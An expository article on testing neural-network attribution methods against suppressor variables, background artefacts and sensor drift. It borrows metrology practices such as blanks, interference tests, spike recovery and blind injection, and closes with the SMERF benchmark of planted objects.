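# Testing neural network attributions with controlled background artefacts and sensor drift

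## What is an attribution, and what would make one correct?

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of a neural network's input contributed to one of the network's outputs. These parts are called features, and they can be the pixels of an image, the channels of a sensor, the wavelengths of a spectrum or the words of a text. The network can be treated as a function $f$, with weights learned from labelled examples, that takes the features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number, such as its score for the class "cancer". An attribution method takes the network and one input and returns a score $\phi_i$ for each feature. Scores drawn over an image form a heatmap called a saliency map, which people use to check whether the network's output depends on sensible parts of the image.

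Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a classifier that detects cancer in X-ray images. The images come from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre, which prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. Cancer is much more common in the stamped images, so a network could do well in training by detecting the stamp. If a saliency map for one of its predictions highlights that corner, the network may be using the stamp, in which case it will fail at a hospital that prints none. But its output may instead depend only on tissue, with the attribution method highlighting the corner because the stamp is bright and has sharp edges.

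Engineers who already suspect the stamp don't need attributions, because they can compare the network's output on the same image with and without it. But nobody can list every artefact in advance, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so people use saliency maps to find the ones they did not think of. This works only if the methods highlight the marks a network uses and not the ones it ignores. Experiments with planted marks, such as the watermarked cats and dogs of *Feature salience* (2026), test whether they do.

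### How the methods compute a score

The oldest approach takes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Many saliency maps show the absolute value of the gradient. A known limitation is that the gradient is close to zero where the output has levelled off, even for a feature that decided the result.

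Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the value of the feature:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference between the gradient and gradient times input with a model of two investments, whose total value in ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is (1.05, 10) whatever the investor put in. If she put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, gradient times input gives (1,050, 100), which reverses the order. Both answers are right, because the gradient shows where an extra coin would grow most, while gradient times input shows how much each investment contributes to the total.

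Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a second input $x'$, the baseline, to stand for "nothing there". For images this is often a black picture. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

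The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. How that total divides among the features depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the baseline (0, 0) gives scores of (½, ½) and the baseline (1, 0) gives (0, 1). The choice of baseline also matters when looking for marks in a background, because each score contains the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. A black pixel therefore scores zero against a black baseline, no matter how much the network depends on it.

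Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let the features arrive one by one in random order; the score of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when it arrives. Written out over all sets $S$ of features that could have arrived before it, this is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

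where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The sum runs over so many sets that exact computation is generally out of reach beyond about 20 features, and the SHAP family of methods approximates it. A network cannot run with features missing, so something has to fill the gaps. SHAP usually draws the fill-in values from reference data as if they had nothing to do with the features still present. The alternative is to draw values that fit the features still present. Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices agree only when the features are statistically independent, which real ones seldom are.

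Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output, calls its value "relevance", and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit $j$ hands its relevance $R_j$ to the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$. The common ε variant adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that this variant is equivalent to gradient times input when the network's only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Agreement between the two methods on such a network therefore does not independently confirm either one.

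Occlusion is the plainest of all. Replace a feature with a neutral value, run the network again and record the difference:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = 0]})$$

On images the experimenter usually covers a whole patch in grey, and the size of the patch changes the resulting map.

### Nuisances, confounds and suppressors

A nuisance variable is anything that changes the input but not the quantity the network should predict, such as the lighting of a photograph or a slow shift in a sensor's zero. A nuisance that leaves a particular trace in the input, like the timestamp, is an artefact.

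The timestamp is also a confound. It correlates with the disease label in the training data, so a network can use it as a shortcut that fails wherever that correlation is absent.

A suppressor is a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is associated with high blood pressure but not with age. Normal blood pressure differs between age groups, so a model diagnoses better if it corrects each reading for the patient's age. Age then influences every diagnosis, although age alone does not help predict who is ill.

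Attribution methods generally don't show whether a highlighted feature is a confound or a suppressor. An engineer needs to know which it is, because removing a confound makes the model work better at new hospitals, whereas removing a suppressor only makes the predictions worse.

### A sensor with a reference channel

The smallest case of a suppressor needs two numbers. A sensor should measure a signal $s$, but its reading also contains a drift $d$. A second channel, shielded from the signal, records the drift alone:

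$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The task is to recover the signal $s$, which varies independently of the drift. The best possible model, $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, recovers it exactly. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) use this form of the example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) work through a two-class version in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*.

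If $s = 3$ and $d = 2$, the channels read 5 and 2, and the model correctly returns 3. The gradient is (1, −1), so gradient times input gives (5, −2). Integrated gradients, Shapley values, LRP and occlusion also give (5, −2) if the baseline or fill-in value is zero, because they all reduce to weight times value for a model that only adds and subtracts. The reference channel gets a sizeable score even though it contains no information about $s$. If the drift grows to 4 and the signal stays at 3, the output is still 3, but the scores become (7, −4).

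Keeping only the top-scoring features does not solve the problem. If the reference channel recorded the drift at a third of its strength, the best model would be $x_1 - 3x_2$, and the gradient would rank the uninformative channel first. The problem also occurs in nonlinear models. Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with three channels, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best classifier computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. The gradient of that expression with respect to the pure drift channel is $s_1 - s_2$, which is almost never zero.

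### Three meanings of "correct"

Is the −2 a mistake? That depends on what the scores are for.

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model relies on, and a model relies on a feature if changing that feature in the input changes the output. Overwriting $x_2$ with 0 makes the model return 5 instead of 3, so the model relies on $x_2$, and (5, −2) is faithful. But real drift enters both channels and cancels, so a change in $d$ never changes the output. The reliance shows only when someone edits one channel and leaves the other alone. Haufe and colleagues use this to question the idea of a model "using" a feature.

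The second meaning concerns the data. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, and Haufe and colleagues later named this the statistical association property:

$$\phi_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

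The symbol on the right means that feature $x_j$ and target $y$ are not independent. By this standard, the attribution (5, −2) is wrong because $x_2$ and $s$ are independent by construction. A method called Pattern meets the standard by scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output over the whole dataset. Here, that covariance is the variance of $s$ for the first channel and exactly zero for the second. But an engineer who removed the reference channel because its score was zero would get 5 instead of the correct answer, 3.

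How well a method scores can therefore depend on the test. A common test of faithfulness is to delete features and check whether the predictions get worse. Deleting $x_2$ raises the mean squared error from zero to the average of $d^2$, so this test favours gradient times input over Pattern. A benchmark that scores methods by association favours Pattern instead. Wilming and colleagues derived the same behaviour for their two-class version, where deletion assigns importance to the suppressor whenever the noise in the two channels is correlated.

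No method that uses only the model and one input can satisfy the association condition in general. Suppose that $x_1$ is a shop's revenue, $x_2$ is its costs, the two vary independently, and the target is profit. The best model is again $x_1 - x_2$, and for values of 5 and 2 the scores are again (5, −2), but now both features are associated with the target. Distinguishing this case from the sensor example requires the training data. The methods that Wilming and colleagues found to give the suppressor exactly zero all used the statistics of the data.

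The case for the condition is that people tend to assume the features an attribution highlights are related to the label. A hiring model may put weight on an applicant's sex because sex predicts the label, or because the model subtracts a sex-related offset from some other feature. An auditor who assumes the first may condemn a model for removing a bias. Scientists who look for the causes of a disease in a heatmap likewise assume that the highlighted features are related to the disease. Some advocates of faithfulness make a similar assumption. Zhou and colleagues hold that any reliance on features uninformative about the label harms performance. This is reasonable for their example, a white border on randomly chosen images, but false for the reference channel.

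The condition has gaps of its own, though. Its proponents call it necessary but not sufficient. A program that ignored the network and plotted how strongly each pixel correlates with the label would satisfy it. The condition also applies to one feature at a time. In the three-channel case above, neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone is associated with the label, because the label depends on how the signs of $s_1$ and $s_2$ combine. Taken literally, the condition would forbid scores above zero for both channels, even though together they carry the information about the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave interacting features to future work.

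Finally, "correct" can mean plausible to a human expert. An engineer who knows that $x_2$ is a drift reference will find a negative score there natural, while one who doesn't will suspect a fault. The weakness of this standard is that the same scores can pass or fail depending on what the expert knows. Zhou and colleagues stress that a person and a network can reach the same prediction by different routes, so a heatmap that highlights the tumour may satisfy a radiologist even though the network relies on the stamp. Networks can also use patterns that no expert knows yet, and Haufe and colleagues warn that an expert may then reject a correct attribution. They also warn that an expert who consistently sees a suppressor highlighted may come to believe it matters for the disease.

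In the X-ray example, suppose the network depends only on tissue, but the map still highlights the stamp. The map meets the association condition because the stamp is associated with cancer in the training data. It is also plausible, since a radiologist who has heard of networks taking shortcuts will think she has found one. But it is a false alarm, and she can recognise it as one only if she knows from a source other than the map what the network relies on.

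## How do other measurement sciences test for interference and drift?

Metrology, the science of measurement, has long dealt with the radiologist's problem. A thermometer's reading does not show whether the thermometer is faulty, and a blood test result does not show whether another substance in the blood raised it. Engineers and chemists therefore test an instrument by changing something that should not affect its reading, or by measuring something whose value they already know. Researchers can test attributions in the same ways, but each test depends on conditions that attributions may not meet.

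### The vocabulary

The standard terms come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM). The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) published the third edition (VIM3) in 2008. The committee also maintains the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which explains how to calculate the uncertainty of a result.

A measurand is the "quantity intended to be measured" (JCGM, VIM3, *measurand*). If an engineer wants the length of a one-metre steel rod at 20 °C but measures it at 23 °C, the rod will be about 0.035 mm longer, so she has to correct her reading even if her instrument is perfect. The value an instrument gives is its indication, which need not be the same kind of quantity as the measurand (JCGM, VIM3, *indication*). For example, a thermocouple senses temperature but gives a voltage.

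An influence quantity changes how an instrument's reading relates to the quantity being measured, without changing that quantity. JCGM's entry *influence quantity* uses the example of a micrometer, a tool for measuring small lengths. The micrometer's temperature is an influence quantity because a warm micrometer gives a different reading for the same rod, but the rod's temperature is not, because it changes the rod itself. (The GUM uses the term more broadly, for both.) The timestamp on an X-ray is an influence quantity in the narrow sense if it changes the network's output, since it doesn't change the patient's tissue.

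A measuring system is selective if its result for one quantity does not depend on others in the sample. JCGM's entry *selectivity of a measuring system* includes the example of a blood test for creatinine, a waste product, whose result is not affected by glucose, urate, ketones or protein. Chemists usually claim selectivity only for concentrations within stated limits. For example, a test that is unaffected by a little glucose may fail at the higher concentrations that can occur in a diabetic patient's blood.

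JCGM defines calibration as a two-step process. The first step is to measure standards with known values and record how the instrument's readings relate to those values, with the uncertainties of both. The second is to use that relation to convert readings into results. For example, if a thermometer reads 0.5 in melting ice (0 °C) and 102.5 in boiling water at 100 °C, and is linear in between, a reading of 51.5 corresponds to (51.5 − 0.5)/1.02 = 50 °C. In machine learning, "calibration" usually refers to a different property, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

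Instrumental drift is a change in readings over time caused by the instrument itself. JCGM's entry *instrumental drift* excludes changes caused by the quantity being measured or by any recognised influence quantity. Under this definition, a gas sensor has drifted if it reads higher after a year because its surface has aged, but not if it reads higher every afternoon because the room is warm. Both effects shift a network's input in the same kind of way, so both count as drift when testing attributions.

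Commutability is a property of a reference material, the sample with a known value that laboratories use for calibration. According to Miller (2019), the same amount of the measurand must produce the same response in the reference material as in patients' samples, on different measuring systems. Suppose procedure 2 reads 10% higher than procedure 1 on every patient's blood, but both read 5.0 on the reference material. A laboratory that trusts the material will conclude that the procedures agree, even though its patients' results still differ by 10%. In its entry *commutability of a reference material*, JCGM accordingly compares the relation between two procedures' results on the material with the relation between their results on other samples, usually routine ones. Miller, Schimmel and colleagues (2018) call the property essential for any reference material in a chain of calibrations in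 *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1*.

### Two instruments in one chain

*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) fits neural networks into this vocabulary. A trained network serves as a measurement model, the function that turns sensor readings into a value for the measurand. The sensor and network together form an instrument, whose measurand is a quantity in the world, such as a temperature.

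An attribution method is a separate instrument that measures the network. If it is meant to be faithful, its measurand is how much the network relies on feature $i$, and its indication is the score $\phi_i$. The network and the attribution method can fail independently. A drifting sensor can make the network output the wrong temperature while the attribution correctly shows which channel the network relied on. The network can also output the right temperature while the attribution highlights a channel the network doesn't use.

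The two-channel sensor shows why testers need to specify which instrument they are testing. When the sensor's drift grew, the model's output did not change, so the sensor and model together passed an interference test. The gradient did not change either, but the gradient-times-input scores did. Whether that change counts as interference depends on the measurand, the quantity the scores are meant to measure. The drift interfered with the scores if they are meant to measure how much the signal contributed to the output, but not if they are meant to measure each channel's contribution relative to zero, because the channels really did change.

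Adel and colleagues argue that explainable AI supports traceability, the link from a measurement to a reference standard. But traceability depends on a chain of calibrations, so an attribution method can support it only if someone has calibrated the method too. They also stress that a measurement without a stated uncertainty is incomplete. By that rule, most saliency maps are incomplete, because they show one score per pixel and no margin of error.

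Classifiers raise a further difficulty because JCGM's entry *measurement* excludes nominal properties, such as "cancer" or "cat", which have no size or order. ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the draft fourth edition that went to a vote between April and July 2026, keeps the definition of measurement but adds a chapter on "examinations" of nominal properties, with their own terms for calibration and uncertainty. A network's numerical score for "cancer" can still have an attribution, but it is less clear what quantity in the patient the score measures. According to JCGM's minutes of its *28th Meeting* (2026), the group responsible for the GUM held a workshop on AI in November 2025, where participants saw a need for terms that metrologists and AI researchers share.

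### The blank

A blank is a sample that resembles the real ones but contains none of what the chemist is looking for. JCGM's entry *blank indication* covers both an absent quantity and one that does not contribute to the indication. The chemist measures the blank several times, takes the average $\bar{x}_{\text{blank}}$ and subtracts it from the sample's reading:

$$x_{\text{net}} = x_{\text{sample}} - \bar{x}_{\text{blank}}$$

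Suppose ten blanks average 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A sample that reads 0.50 has a net value of 0.38. A sample that reads 0.15 has a net value of 0.03, which is less than three standard deviations of the blank (0.06), so by a common rule of thumb the chemist cannot claim to have found anything. JCGM's entry *null measurement uncertainty* describes this range near zero, where a very small quantity is indistinguishable from noise.

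The blank has to match the real samples in everything except the substance being measured. Pure water is a poor blank for a blood test because it lacks the proteins that may cause the false signal. VIM3 treats "background indication" as another name for the blank indication, but the entry *blank indication* from IUPAC, the international union of chemists, treats them as different concepts in analytical chemistry.

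For an attribution, the blank is a network that has learned nothing about the label, such as an untrained one. A blank is especially important here because software often scales a saliency map so that its highest score is the brightest. A map of meaningless scores then looks as vivid as a meaningful one, and only comparing the unscaled scores with those from a blank shows the difference.

### The paired interference test

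Clinical chemists test for interference by splitting one sample in two. They take blood serum with a typical amount of the measurand, add the suspected interfering substance to one half, and add the same volume of plain solvent to the other. They measure both halves several times and take the difference between the averages:

$$\Delta(c) = \bar{y}_{\text{with}}(c) - \bar{y}_{\text{without}}$$

Here $c$ is the concentration of the interfering substance. JCGM defines *variation due to an influence quantity* with the same form, as the difference in indication between two values of the influence quantity when the measured value is held fixed.

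The split matters because patients with a lot of the interfering substance in their blood may also be sicker, so comparing them with other patients would mix the effect of the interference with that of the illness. Likewise, comparing stamped X-rays with other patients' unstamped ones, rather than with unstamped copies of the same images, would mix the effect of the stamp with that of the disease.

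If the first comparison shows a difference, the chemists repeat it at several doses. Suppose a serum contains 100 µmol/L of creatinine, and adding 1, 2 and 4 mmol/L of a ketone raises the reading to 103, 106 and 112. That is a rise of 3 µmol/L for each mmol/L of ketone. If doctors can tolerate an error of 10 µmol/L, the test is usable up to about 3.3 mmol/L of ketone. Testing only 1 mmol/L would have missed this limit, because the error at that dose is harmless. The chemists also repeat the series at different creatinine concentrations, because the size of the interference may depend on them.

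The number of repeats follows from the smallest difference $\Delta_{\min}$ that matters and the standard deviation $s$ of a single reading. For a 5% risk of declaring an interference that is not there and a 10% risk of missing a real one, each half needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,s}{\Delta_{\min}}\right)^2$$

readings. With $s = 5$ and $\Delta_{\min} = 10$ this gives 5.2, so six.

The method applies to attributions almost unchanged. An experimenter compares the scores for the same input with and without the nuisance, at several strengths. Running a deterministic method such as integrated gradients twice on the same image and network gives the same scores, so the second run adds no information. Useful repeats come from different images and from networks retrained from scratch.

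### Spike recovery

The paired interference test adds something that should not matter. Spike recovery adds a known amount of the measurand itself, and asks how much of it the instrument finds:

$$R = \frac{x_{\text{spiked}} - x_{\text{unspiked}}}{x_{\text{added}}} \times 100\%$$

A chemist adds 5.0 mg/L of lead to a water sample that reads 4.0 mg/L. If the new reading is 8.5 mg/L, the recovery is 4.5/5.0 = 90%, so something in the water is keeping a tenth of the added lead from being measured.

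Recovery cannot reveal a constant false signal. If an impurity raised both readings by 1.0, they would be 5.0 and 9.5, and the recovery would still be 90%. A suitable blank would reveal the impurity but not the hidden tenth, because a blank contains no lead. Laboratories therefore use both tests. Together they can still miss an error, since lead that the chemist has just added may be easier to detect than lead bound to particles in the water.

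To apply the recovery test to attributions, an experimenter adds a mark that the network relies on and checks whether the mark's score matches that reliance. Integrated gradients is complete, so a mark that raises the output by 2 raises the total of the scores by exactly 2, however the method distributes them across the input. A recovery test on the total therefore cannot fail, and the test is informative only if the experimenter checks how much of the 2 falls on the mark.

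### Reference checks and run order

Against drift, laboratories measure a standard with a known value again and again during the day. The average of its indications minus its reference value is what JCGM calls instrumental bias. If $b(t)$ is this bias at time $t$, the corrected reading is

$$x_{\text{corrected}}(t) = x(t) - b(t)$$

Suppose an instrument reads 0.1 higher with every run, and a chemist uses it to compare materials A and B, which both have a true value of 10.0. If she measures A in runs 1 to 5 and B in runs 6 to 10, the averages are 10.3 and 10.8, so B appears to have a higher value. She can correct for this drift if she also measures a standard with a known value of 10.0 before the first run and after the last. The instrument would read 10.0 and then 11.1 for the standard, which are biases of 0 and 1.1. A straight line between these two biases gives the amount to subtract from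 each run, and both materials then average 10.0.

Randomising the order protects her even when she has no standard. If she draws the order of the ten runs by lot, the drift no longer favours either material. In this example, it still typically produces a difference of about 0.2 between them, as often in favour of A as of B. Randomisation turns the drift's effect from a systematic error into scatter that she can see and allow for, although the drift itself remains.

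Run order also matters when people collect data to train a network. If an engineer records all the healthy machines in March and all the faulty ones in April, drift becomes a confound. The network can then separate the classes by how far the sensor has drifted, and correcting the attribution afterwards won't change that.

Thermocouples in furnaces degrade with heat, so their readings drift by an unknown amount. As Adel and colleagues describe it, NPL's self-validating thermocouple has a built-in reference, a small piece of metal with a known melting point. As the furnace heats up and the metal melts, the reading plateaus for a while, and the difference between the plateau and the known melting point shows how far the thermocouple has drifted. People used to find the start of the plateau by eye, but NPL has since developed a machine-learning model with a few interpretable parameters that finds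 it and estimates the uncertainty. Because the reference goes through the same heat as the sensor, this check is more convincing than an occasional comparison in a clean laboratory, though a single melting point gives the error at only one temperature.

An attribution method is software and does not age, although a new library version or a different random seed can change its scores. When attributions change over a sensor's lifetime, the cause is usually a change in the input or a retrained network. The equivalent of a reference check is to take a fixed network whose reliance on its input features is known and recompute its attributions on data from different dates.

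### Blind injection

In the four practices described so far, the people using the instrument know that it is being tested. Gravitational-wave astronomers have also tested themselves. Their detectors, two LIGO sites in the United States and Virgo in Italy, measure tiny changes in the distance between mirrors several kilometres apart. A small team had permission to move the mirrors to imitate a passing wave, and to keep the date and details secret. The other scientists knew only that such a simulated signal, called an injection, might occur.

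In September 2010 the search software flagged a strong signal, apparently from two merging compact objects such as neutron stars or black holes. Analysts estimated that noise would produce such an event only about once in 7,000 years. They checked the detectors, estimated the objects' masses and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011 the injection team opened the sealed envelope and revealed that it had planted the signal. When a real signal arrived in September 2015, the scientists first had to rule out another injection.

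This exercise tested the mirrors, the software, the statistics and the analysts' judgement together. But one success is weak evidence of how often the whole system works. If analysts find all $n$ of $n$ hidden signals, the 95% lower limit for their detection rate is $0.05^{1/n}$. For one injection that limit is 5%, and it takes 59 successes in a row to show a rate of at least 95%. Blind injections take a lot of people's time, so astronomers measure detection rates mainly with large numbers of simulated signals that nobody has to investigate by hand.

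To test attributions, an experimenter could train some networks on data with a hidden artefact and others on clean data, then ask analysts to tell them apart using only the saliency maps. Without the clean networks, an analyst who reported an artefact every time would get a perfect score.

### From gradients to uncertainty

The GUM combines the uncertainties of several inputs into the uncertainty of a result. For a result $y = f(x_1, \dots, x_d)$, the law of propagation of uncertainty is

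$$u^2(y) = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 u^2(x_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\, r_{ij}\, u(x_i)\,u(x_j)$$

where $u(x_i)$ is the uncertainty of input $i$, expressed as a standard deviation, and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the errors of inputs $i$ and $j$. The GUM calls the derivatives sensitivity coefficients. They are the same gradients that the oldest attribution method shows as scores.

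For the two-channel sensor, $f = x_1 - x_2$ and the sensitivities are 1 and −1. If each channel has an uncertainty of 0.2 and their errors have a correlation of $r$, the law reduces to

$$u^2(y) = 0.04 + 0.04 - 2r \times 0.04 = 0.08\,(1 - r)$$

With independent errors, $r = 0$ and the uncertainty of the result is 0.28. If the error is drift that both channels share completely, $r = 1$ and the uncertainty is 0. The gradient is (1, −1) in both cases, so an engineer cannot tell from it whether drift would affect her result. An attribution that scores each channel separately has the same limitation, because it corresponds to the first sum in the law and leaves out the second.

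She can repair this by treating the drift $d$ as an input of its own. The chain rule adds up its effects through all the channels:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial d} = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial d}$$

For the two channels this gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. It also works for the three-channel classifier $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, where the drift enters the channels with factors of 1, −1 and 1. The gradient there is $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$, and adding up the effects of the drift gives $s_2 - s_1 + (s_1 - s_2) = 0$, so the classifier is immune to drift. The repair works only if the engineer knows how drift enters each channel, which she cannot learn from the network's gradients alone.

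The law also relies on a straight-line approximation. If $f = x^2$ and the input is 0, the sensitivity is zero and so is the calculated uncertainty, although any error in $x$ changes the result. Gradients have the same weakness where a network's output has levelled off. The GUM allows for higher-order terms, but according to the JCGM's minutes, its working group found a significant inconsistency in how the guide treats them and began a final circulation of an amendment in December 2025. *Modelling of Measuring Systems* (Schiering, Eichstädt and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual alternative for strongly curved functions, which is to run many random inputs through the model and look at the spread of the results.

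All these calculations take $f$ as given. Schiering and colleagues call a model a white box if it follows from known physics, and note that it adds no uncertainty of its own when the relationships are clearly known. Most neural networks are closer to black-box models, which are fitted to data without knowledge of the internal structure and need a separate evaluation of how wrong the function itself may be.

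### When two learned models disagree

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, asks what this means for models that people use as instruments. Two thermometers of different construction count as measuring the same quantity because they agree, within calibration and noise. Two learned models can have equally small errors and still turn the same observations into different values. She proposes a requirement called measurement stability. Let $M_z$ be the set of all models that the same training and validation procedure could have produced for a quantity $z$. The measurement is stable if

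$$m_1\big(g_1(o), c\big) \approx m_2\big(g_2(o), c\big) \quad \text{for all } m_1, m_2 \in M_z,\; o \in O,\; c \in C_z$$

Here $o$ is a raw observation, $g_1$ and $g_2$ turn it into the features that each model takes, and $c$ is a context, such as a season or a hospital, that does not change the meaning of $z$. The sign ≈ allows for differences that do not matter on the scale of measurement, such as a change of units. Stability requires different models to agree on the same observation, whereas robustness requires one model's output to survive changes to its input.

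Žliobaitė's case study uses two linear models to predict temperature from a public dataset of air-quality readings. Both models use absolute and relative humidity, and each also uses a different pair of the station's chemical gas sensors. She trained them on the first 60% of the records, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%. The models had similar errors, similar coverage of their prediction intervals and a similar loss of accuracy when she added noise. But the difference between their predictions varied systematically with the true temperature, within a range of roughly −0.3 to +0.4 °C. She concludes that by her definition neither output counts as a measurement of temperature.

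That verdict seems too strong for this experiment. With mean squared errors of up to about 2, the models are typically wrong by more than a degree, so their predictions differ from each other far less than from the thermometer readings. Least squares also pulls predictions towards the average, slightly more in the less accurate model, so almost any two such models will differ in a way that depends on temperature. The data also cover only a short period, because her code discards every record with a missing value in any column, and one column that neither model uses is empty for most of the year. The example shows that similar error figures can hide a systematic difference, but not how large such differences become in neural networks.

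Žliobaitė also holds that when two models disagree, her framework does not justify calling one valid and the other invalid. That is right when there is no reference value. Here, however, a thermometer recorded the true temperature, and a metrologist would compare each model with it. Agreement between models is not enough to show that they are correct, as she acknowledges, because models that all learned from the same drifting sensor may agree on the same wrong value.

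She argues that conclusions from attribution methods are meaningful only to the extent that the underlying measurements are stable. This holds if the aim is to learn about temperature. But faithful attributions for her two models have to differ because the models use different gas sensors, and each attribution can still correctly describe its own model. An engineer who trains several networks and finds different attributions should check whether the networks rely on different features before blaming the attribution method.

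### Counterparts for attributions

Each of the five practices has one version for the sensor and its network and another for the attribution method. The practices need a defined measurand, because without one nobody can tell whether a changed score is an error. Most also need a reference value, which for attributions means establishing what the network relies on without using the attribution itself. The test samples must also behave like real ones. A planted watermark is a kind of reference material, but it is still an open question whether it is commutable with the artefacts that occur in real data.

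| Practice | Sensor with its network | Attribution method | What the attribution test presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Measure a sample that contains none of the measurand; the output should be close to zero | Compute scores for a network that has learned nothing about the label | An agreed meaning of "nothing learned", and a blank that otherwise resembles the real network |
| Paired interference test | Compare outputs for the same input with and without the nuisance, at several strengths | Compare scores for the same pairs, and set the change against the change in reliance | A measurand that settles whether the scores should change, and a nuisance that resembles natural ones |
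| Spike recovery | Add a known amount of signal and see how much of it appears in the output | Plant a mark on which the network relies and see how much of the score falls on it | A reference value for the reliance, and a mark that behaves like natural features |
| Reference checks with randomised run order | Measure a standard repeatedly, and mix the order of the other samples | Recompute scores for a fixed network on data from different dates, in mixed order | A reliance that is known at each date, and reference inputs that drift as real ones do |
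| Blind injection | Hide false signals in the data and see whether the analysts report them | Hide artefacts in the training data of some networks, and ask people to find those networks from the maps | Proof that the networks learned the hidden artefacts, and artefacts that do not look planted |

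## How do we know what the model really uses?

To calibrate an attribution method, an experimenter must already know how the network uses its input features. She cannot infer this from high accuracy, because the X-ray network could achieve it by detecting either the tissue or the stamp. Instead, she can design the training data so that only certain features predict the label, change the labels of existing data, set the network's weights by hand, or edit the input and record how the output changes.

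### Designing the data

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF from images simple enough to control completely. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels with a black background, and can contain a white letter, a large white box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small white box (4 by 4), all at random positions. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box present or absent, which makes 12 kinds of image, or "buckets". A rule such as "1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0" labels each bucket, and a small convolutional network learns from images in all the buckets.

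The experimenters then test the trained network on new images from each bucket. Some buckets differ in only one object, so comparing them shows how that object affects the output. If the network is almost always right across the buckets, the experimenters conclude that it follows the rule. They can then check saliency maps against the rule. For an image with a large box and a letter, the map should highlight the box and leave the letter dark.

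Kim and colleagues used seven rules. Two depend on a single object, and they call this simple reasoning. The other five are complex. One of these returns 1 only if both boxes are present, and another uses the large box if the small one is present and the letter otherwise. The main score is the share of total attribution that falls on the relevant objects, and a method passes if this share is above 0.5. The large box covers 100 of the 4,096 pixels, so a map that spread its scores evenly would give the box a share of 0.024.

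With simple rules and black backgrounds, most methods passed on average, including integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP that passes back differences from a reference input) and Grad-CAM (which weights the network's last convolutional feature maps by their gradients). The plain gradient failed. So did SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and two methods that pass back only positive signals. The share of attribution on the relevant object fell as more objects appeared in the image, although the rule did not depend on the added objects.

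Every method did worse on complex rules. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely reached 0.5 on average, and Grad-CAM fell further. Only a variant of LRP passed in every bucket for a complex rule, and it did so only for the rule that needs both boxes. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from the maps.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums and compared each method's worst bucket. Scores fell for both kinds of rule, and even with simple rules every method scored far below 0.5. Some of this drop may not reflect errors in the methods, because a white box has no fixed contrast with a photograph. A network may therefore need the pixels around the box to find its edges, and a faithful map would then highlight some background.

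The bucket test shows which objects matter, but not which of their pixels do. A network could recognise a box by its corners alone. Sometimes even the relevant objects are unclear from the rule. Suppose the rule uses the large box if the small one is present and the letter otherwise, and an image contains both boxes and a B. The reference map marks both boxes as relevant, but only removing the large box changes the label. Without the small box, the rule uses the letter instead, and B also gives 1.

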